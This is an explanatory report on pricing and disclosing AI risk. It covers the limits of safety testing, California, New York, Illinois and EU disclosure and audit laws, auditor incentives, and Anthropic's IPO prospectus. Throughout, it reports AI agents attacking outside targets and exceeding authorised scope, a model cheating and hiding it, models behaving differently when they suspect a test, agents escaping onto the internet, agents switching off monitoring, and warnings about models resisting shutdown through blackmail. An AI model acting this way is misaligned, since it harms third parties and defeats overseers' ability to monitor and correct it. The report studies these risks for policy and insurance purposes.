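A company that gave Astra 10,000 ordinary tasks should therefore not expect 2,920 attacks, because most of the tasks would offer no reason to attack anyone and the filters would be on. To estimate a yearly loss, an insurer would need to know how often clients' work resembled AISI's scenarios, how often the filters failed, and how much damage the attacks caused. Damage is far from certain. Reuters reported in August, in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had attacked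 outside companies during tests without causing any reported damage.

OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because the tests counted different behaviour in different situations. But an insurer that relied on OpenAI's test would charge Sol's users more than Astra's, and one that relied on AISI's would do the opposite.

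### What a clean test can rule out

If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20 comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is why the buyer with 1,000 clean runs could still face up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Larger tests lower that limit. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to simulate GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. If a test of that size found no failures, the limit would be about one in 18,000, or 56 in a million uses.

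The rule assumes independent runs. If an evaluator runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model behaves the same way on every repeat of a scenario, the 1,000 runs provide little more evidence than 50 would, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 6%.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which the developers themselves doubt. Anthropic, for example, warns that Claude Opus 5.5 often seems to suspect it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results.

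Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 900 of 1,000 clean runs. Only the other 100 runs provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. If the model suspected a test in every run, its failure rate in real use could be anything, and another million clean runs would not help. The evaluator usually can't tell how often the model suspected a test, because its output may not show it.

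Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra might have attacked more freely because it had detected that the targets were not real. AISI still thinks the model might try such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. OpenAI says that in one of these, during AISI's tests in July, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions after AISI had given the agents live internet access.

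GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and hiding it, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release can't determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An insurer that gave a discount for a clean test could therefore be rewarding a model that was only better at hiding its behaviour.

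### Ranking models and holding them back

Tests can still be useful to people who don't need a yearly probability. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has a dangerous ability, and one success can be enough to show that. Mythos Preview completed three attacks, which showed it could take over a weakly defended network, whatever its exact success rate.

A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so it might have done better with more. AISI likewise describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do. Tests of dangerous abilities mostly show the minimum size of a risk, but an insurer has to worry about how large it could be.

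Developers have acted on this kind of evidence. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its capabilities, and OpenAI says it needed stronger protections against cyber abuse before it could release Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

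Rankings of ability also seem more dependable than rankings of behaviour. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded every time they finished and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, a difference that is hard to explain by luck. An insurer could use ability rankings to decide which new models to investigate first, but not to set a client's premium, because a more capable model might be safer for the client that uses it and more dangerous for everyone else.

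Some people doubt that these abilities lead to large losses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a few months without a catastrophe can't rule out one that happens once in ten years.

### Turning test results into risk estimates

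To handle estimates like those in the earlier table, risk modellers treat each figure as a range, have a computer draw a value from each range thousands of times, and look at the spread of the results. This is better than multiplying all the low estimates together and then all the high ones, because it is unlikely that every guess is wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that each true figure lies between its low and high estimates. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated and that each figure follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice when an estimate could be several times too high or too low. Nine in ten results would then fall between about $90 and $19,000 a year, with an average of about $5,000. The top of that range is about 210 times the bottom, instead of 32,000 times.

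The same calculation shows what the insurer should try to learn next. Knowing the exact chance of success once inside, which AISI measures, would shrink the gap only from 210-fold to about 200-fold. Knowing exactly how often attackers got round the safeguards would shrink it to about 84-fold, and knowing how many attacks to expect would shrink it to about 38-fold.

Cyber insurers can avoid some of this guessing by starting from their own claims data. If 2% of clients make a claim each year and the average claim is $300,000, the expected annual loss is $6,000 per client. If AI raised the number of successful attacks by 20% to 200%, the expected loss would rise to between $7,200 and $18,000. That is still a wide range, but an insurer could set a price within it and adjust the price as claims came in.

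An article on Mythos Preview from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that insurers' actuaries reconsider how often they expect claims, including in their catastrophe models. It singles out failures at suppliers that many companies share, such as Amazon Web Services, and suggests giving more weight to a client's vulnerability and resilience.

For this method, the most useful test would measure how much more human attackers achieve with a model than without it. AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy. It has released statistical tools that help evaluators decide when they have done enough runs. These tools make test results more precise, but they don't supply the missing figures.

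The method also needs a history of claims to start from. Insurers have one for stolen data and ransomware, but not for biological attacks or for a fault in one model that affects thousands of clients at once. For those risks, they would have to rely on expert estimates, which could easily vary too widely to set a premium.

Developers already have some of the missing information. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to detect cyber abuse, looks for more of it afterwards and disrupts the people responsible. It should have some idea of how often people try to misuse its models and how often its classifiers miss an attempt that it catches later. Insurers can't get those figures by testing a model themselves, and even a rough count would narrow their estimates more than another hundred runs on a simulated network would.

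## Disclosure and audit laws in California, Illinois, New York and the EU

California, Illinois, New York and the EU have passed laws that make developers share some of what they know about their models. Much of this information goes only to officials, and what the American laws make public mostly concerns catastrophes, which tend to hurt people other than the customer.

### What California makes public

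California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

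The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
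- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out most of the losses that customers and insurers worry about. A fault that made a model misread tax rules could cost 1,000 companies $2 million each, or $2 billion in total, and still not count, because the model would have done nothing on the definition's list. If a criminal directed a model as it broke into a hospital's computers, the attack might also fall outside the definition, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only when no human is meaningfully in charge.

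Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. It must describe, among other things, how they decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards they then add, how they use outside evaluators, and how they handle risks from using their models internally. They must follow the framework and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

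Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller companies, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put this in a system card, so those that already published detailed cards may have had little to add.

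SB 53 does not set a common format or measure for these assessments. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risk. One developer could comply by calling its risk "low" and another by estimating it at 0.1% a year. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

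The law gives readers one new reason to believe a system card. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, although Anthropic considers internal use the more likely way for misalignment to cause a catastrophe.

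Frontier developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
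- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to the allegations in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But it could probably qualify only under the clause on deception, because there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of anything close to $1 billion in damage. If the agents had broken out without deceiving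 OpenAI, the company might have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the report showed 12 incidents among five developers, an insurer couldn't tell whether they were spread evenly or all came from one developer. It could raise premiums for all five, but that would penalise the careful developers as much as the careless one.

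The confidentiality also makes it hard to judge how well the law is working. Outsiders can read the frameworks and system cards that developers have published, but not what developers have sent to the state. California's legislators justified this by saying that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or interferes with the response to an incident. That is a good argument for withholding the details of an unfixed software weakness, but a weaker one for withholding the number of incidents at each company.

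A large developer that breaks the rules, or fails to follow its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

### OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treats it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, although OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

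OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In OpenAI's view, the safeguards were necessary only if such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

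OpenAI also admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts.

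Before the dispute, when OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only risk category that triggered the safeguards against misalignment. That fits the Midas Project's interpretation better than OpenAI's, but it doesn't settle whether autonomy was also required.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it did bring a case, OpenAI might not be able to use good faith as a defense, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made in good faith but has no similar exception for companies that fail to follow their frameworks.

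Even if OpenAI was right, a customer who read the framework in January could reasonably have expected safeguards that OpenAI did not think it had promised. The law also gives developers an incentive to write vaguely. A company can break the law by leaving out a specific safeguard it promised, but a violation is much harder to show if it promised only "appropriate measures". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as very low, because a company can adopt almost any safety plan if it is honest about the plan and follows it.

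OpenAI could also define the most serious harms differently from California. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that gravely injured 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but below OpenAI's. OpenAI says its safety measures also address many smaller harms.

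### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it very similar to the laws in California and Illinois. All three laws require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but its law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California forbids developers to punish employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general.

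Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical documentation to companies that build products on their models, and more detailed documentation to regulators on request. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

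| | Public | Customers | Officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Nothing extra | Risks from internal use, incidents, whistleblowers' reports |
| New York (RAISE) | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Nothing extra | Risk assessments, incidents |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and audit reports from 2028 | Nothing extra | Risk assessments, incidents |
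| EU (AI Act) | Summary of training data | Technical documentation for companies that build on the model | Fuller documentation, including safety test results for the most capable models, and serious incidents |

Only the EU requires developers to provide documentation specifically for customers. It is supposed to help customers understand what a model can and can't do, but the required contents are mostly facts such as the model's size, its licence and the kinds of input it accepts. Developers don't have to include how often the model fails at a given job. The safety test results go to regulators rather than to buyers or insurers.

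Developers vary widely in how much they disclose voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may be because the researchers added new companies and questions. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people used their models after release, which is close to what insurers most need to know. The scores measure only disclosure, so IBM's 95 does not show that its models are safer than other companies' models.

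The American laws may also change or disappear. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state laws on AI safety, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes. Federal law also overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. In September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", but the accord is voluntary.

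### Yearly audits in Illinois

Under each of these laws, the developer writes its own public documents. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois added one in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, screening for conflicts of interest, and publication of the results.

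The audit checks compliance, so it will not by itself show how dangerous a model is. If a framework commits the developer to running 100 tests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can check that the developer ran them and reported the results honestly, but the audit would not establish whether 100 tests were enough. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to decide which interpretation of the framework was correct before deciding whether OpenAI had complied. The audit might still be valuable, because the question would come up in a yearly review instead of depending on a watchdog to notice it.

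Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An insurer could collect the summaries automatically and compare them, though this won't help much if every developer measures something different.

Customers and insurers can't enforce the Illinois or New York law, just as they can't enforce California's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and both laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. A customer who discovered that a developer had ignored its framework would have to persuade an official to act or find another law to sue under.

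California has since taken a voluntary route with SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in a statement published by the California State Senate that the law sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and sets requirements for their expertise. Developers don't have to use these organisations. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

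AB 1405 may have little effect on frontier developers at first. A California Legislature analysis published while the bill was under debate defined a "covered audit" as one that state law requires. SB 53 requires no audits and SB 813 is voluntary, so if the final version kept that definition, it might not cover audits that developers choose to commission.

A voluntary system could still work if good developers used certification to stand out, as the owners of valuable paintings did by paying for appraisals. Insurers could speed this up by offering certified developers lower premiums. But the system only works if the certificate is hard to get. If developers can choose between a strict verifier and a lenient one, and buyers don't know which is which, careless developers will choose the lenient one and buyers will learn little from a certificate.

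Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 and promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see internal incidents, which an outsider who can only query the finished product cannot do. They might also see whether staff followed the framework under time pressure. But both promises are voluntary, so unless a contract or law requires otherwise, each company can choose whom to invite, what they may publish and when they must leave.

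Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress have proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits.

### When the audited company pays

Under SB 315, the developer hires its own auditor. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from the audit and expects to keep the client for ten years if its reports are favourable. A critical report could cost it $20 million in future profits. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of exposure, honesty would be more profitable only if exposure cost the auditor more than $200 million, since 10% of that is $20 million.

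The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. An accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one, but a specialist that audits one of five frontier developers would lose a large part of its market if that client left. It might also worry that the other four would hear it was difficult to work with.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published an experiment that they had run there with the state's pollution regulator, under the title *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. It covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

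- **Random assignment.** The plant could not choose its auditor.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever it reported.
- **Re-checks.** Independent engineers measured emissions again at a random sample of plants.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing convenient numbers instead of measuring.

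Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell, by a fairly modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, presumably because honest audits made them worry that the regulator would punish them.

With random assignment and central payment, the auditor's next job does not depend on this client, so a critical report no longer costs it the $20 million in the sum above. Re-checks raise the chance of exposure. If that chance rose from 10% to 50% and nothing else changed, exposure would need to cost the auditor only $40 million to keep it honest. Because the researchers made most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

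Illinois lets the developer choose and hire its own auditor, with no random assignment or central payment. It relies instead on independence criteria, including a financial one, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A financial criterion can bar an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor may still want the client to hire it again next year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which creates a similar conflict by making the largest online platforms pay for their own yearly audits.

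California could move closer to the Gujarat system with few administrative changes. Once it has a registry of approved auditors, the state could assign one to each developer by lot and pay the auditors from a fee on all developers. If there were five developers and each audit cost $3 million, the fee would need to raise $15 million a year. But the state would first need another law, because neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires audits of frontier developers.

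Re-checks would be harder for AI than for chimneys, where two engineers measuring the same chimney on the same day should get similar readings. Auditors judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate may disagree in good faith, and each would need access to the same confidential records. Re-checks would work best for narrow factual claims, such as how many dangerous requests a given model version refused in a given test. Random assignment also works best with a large pool of qualified auditors, and few people who don't already work for an AI developer can do the job.

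### When nobody has the information

Auditors can only check information that exists. In the 2024 article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure duties can fail for two reasons. Developers may not have the required information because nobody has worked out how to measure it, and officials may lack the staff or expertise to verify what developers tell them.

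The Hugging Face attack supports the argument about missing information. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company in November 2026. Bonta also pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

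SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one catches and reports 90 while the other catches and reports ten, the second looks nine times safer. An insurer that saw only those two counts would give the discount to the developer with the worse monitoring.

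A duty to report can create information about things a company could measure but hasn't bothered to. A large developer that has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk will find it awkward to have no method. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so a reader could see if one developer monitored its agents continuously and another did not. A reporting duty does not help with long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has tried to measure and says it has no definitive test for.

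The argument about officials also fits what happened in California. The state is suing OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even officials with subpoena power struggled to get the facts. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office. He also said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

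Still, Bonta writes in the complaint that the company has admitted to more than 80 cases in which its agents escaped its control during tests. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Victims, researchers and employees can all contradict a developer's account, so officials don't have to verify everything themselves. These sources are more useful for attacks on outsiders than for near misses inside the company, which may leave no victim to complain.

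The figure of 80 would be more useful to an insurer alongside the total number of test sessions. Eighty losses of control in a million sessions would be a rate of 0.008%, while 80 in 10,000 would be 0.8%. The insurer would also need to know how many of the 80 caused damage. In September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards disclosure even when it wasn't sure an incident mattered. More reports would help, but they would also make OpenAI look worse than a competitor that didn't report its incidents.

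Lawsuits may reveal some of the missing facts, since each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. In November, advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's general unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The law lets them ask a court to order changes without waiting for the attorney general.

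The amount at stake in the state's own case is hard to estimate because the penalties depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading safety statement.

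## Securities filings: Anthropic's prospectus and 1,901 AI incidents

Customers and insurers can't sue a developer for breaking SB 53, but investors can sue a company whose securities filings mislead them. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must then publish annual and quarterly reports for as long as the public holds its shares. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and sold its first shares in November.

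### What the law makes a company disclose

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to describe their material risks in a section called "risk factors". A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how large it would be for the company. A lawsuit that could cost $20 million matters a great deal to a company with $50 million in revenue but hardly at all to one with $400 billion.

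This is close to an insurer's calculation of frequency times severity, so a company needs some view of both before it decides what to disclose. Item 105 requires a discussion of risks under clear headings, with a summary of up to two pages if the discussion runs past 15 pages, but it doesn't require the company to publish probabilities or loss estimates.

The discussion still carries legal liability. People who buy shares in a public offering can recover their losses, up to the offering price, if the company's filing misstated a material fact or left out one that the law required. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Liability for later reports is narrower. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues explain in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) that private investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act against the company.

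A company can also get into trouble by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges of this kind over the misuse of its users' data. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million over a data breach.

These rules reward long lists of vaguely worded warnings. A company can add another warning about what "could" happen with almost no downside, and it may help in court, while a number can turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and one then happened, shareholders' lawyers would search its emails for any employee who had given a higher figure, such as 1%. A 1995 law protects many company forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings (IPOs), when a company first sells shares to the public.

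### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. Risk factors filled 80 of the 261 pages in a version journalists saw in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). They fill 93 of 335 pages in the public filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

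Anthropic's 93 pages of risks make up 28% of its prospectus. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 14% of its prospectus to risks when it listed in June. These page counts mean little, though. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's pages also cover chip supplies from Taiwan, the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres.

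The warnings about catastrophe are still unusual. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. It warns that models could resist shutdown or use something like blackmail to keep themselves running, and that criminals could use its models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic also uses its models to help build new ones, and it says an old model could give its successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

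NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes other passages, in which Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will make them correctly. Attackers could get round its safeguards, and its own staff could switch them off by accident. How thoroughly Anthropic checks a customer's identity depends on how the customer accesses the model.

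Anthropic could also lose money because of another developer's carelessness. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warns that a serious incident involving any developer's model could set off a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". This is Trout's Three Mile Island argument from a developer's point of view. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a financial interest in safety measures they cannot improve, at competitors such as OpenAI.

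In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the prospectus played down the danger. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and tries to sound like a normal company. The headlines were still alarming because reporters picked the most striking sentences from 93 pages. He also found two statements that give investors a better idea of what Anthropic will do. The company says that it won't slow its development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves.

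### The passage on insurance

Anthropic says its current insurance may not fully cover harm from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour, or their use in dangerous settings. It warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to adequately cover a catastrophic incident. The National Law Review also quotes Anthropic's warning that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all", which could leave it with large uninsured losses.

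Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate the shortage of cover, unlike companies that sell AI insurance, but its lawyers had reason to warn about anything that might go wrong. The word "may" is therefore weak evidence of how much cover Anthropic could get if it tried.

Anthropic would have to cover an uninsured loss from its own money first. According to thezvi, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Together, these could have paid its $1.5 billion copyright settlement more than 80 times. The $2 billion of compulsory cover that Trout proposes would therefore add little to its ability to pay victims. But harm of $1 trillion could bankrupt the company and leave most of the damages unpaid.

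### What an investor can calculate

Anthropic gives investors figures for ordinary business risks. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, about $1.1 billion of $4.6 billion. It has also promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Those contracts total about seven times its revenue for the year to September 2026. An investor who expects growth to slow can work out roughly when the payments would become a problem.

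The prospectus passages on catastrophe quoted by CBS News, Boston 25 News and NDTV Profit all use "could" and "may", and none gives a probability or a dollar figure. Investors learn that Anthropic considers these events possible, but not how likely it thinks they are. Two careful readers could reach probability estimates that differ by a factor of 100, as they could with the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5.

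Anthropic may not have a reliable number to give. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company's September draft described models' awareness of testing as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

The September draft gives no figure for safety spending either, though spending is easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic calls the work "resource-intensive", says the returns are unclear, and notes that safety competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds. It had said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. Investors can't convert that share into dollars, because the $7.33 billion the company spent on computing in 2025 includes the cost of running models for customers, while the 6% applies only to research. The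 6% also leaves out salaries, and a single week may not be typical.

If Anthropic published its safety spending every quarter, investors could at least see whether that spending kept pace with revenue. The figure would still be a poor measure of safety, because a company can spend a lot on work that doesn't help, and it could raise the figure by relabelling other research as safety work.

### Why the share price is hard to interpret

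Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, above the range it had advertised. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, a rise of 17%. The price can't show whether investors ignored the warnings or read them and accepted the risk.

Suppose a share would be worthless after a catastrophe and worth V otherwise, and the chance of a catastrophe is p. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome would pay

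price = (1 − p) × V

An investor might pay $83 because they think the share is worth $85 without a catastrophe and put the risk at about 2%, or because they think it is worth $166 and put the risk at 50%. The first-day rise is just as ambiguous. If buyers initially put V at $100, the rise could mean that their estimate of the risk fell from 17% to about 3%, or that they still put the risk at 17% but raised their estimate of V to $117. Banks also often price a new share low enough to be sure of selling the whole issue, so first-day rises are common.

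A warning affects a price only if investors learn something new from it. Anthropic had talked about catastrophic risk for years, and newspapers had reported the draft's wording in September. Financial details seem to have mattered more. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after it disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Before the event, $2 trillion was still the usual figure, even though the existential warning had been public for several weeks. But share prices were falling around the world at the time, so the new information may not explain the whole drop.

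The share price also doesn't reflect the views of people who thought the risk was too high and didn't buy. Those who did buy can lose at most what they paid, however much the company harms others. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. New shareholders who become worried can sell, but they can't outvote the founders.

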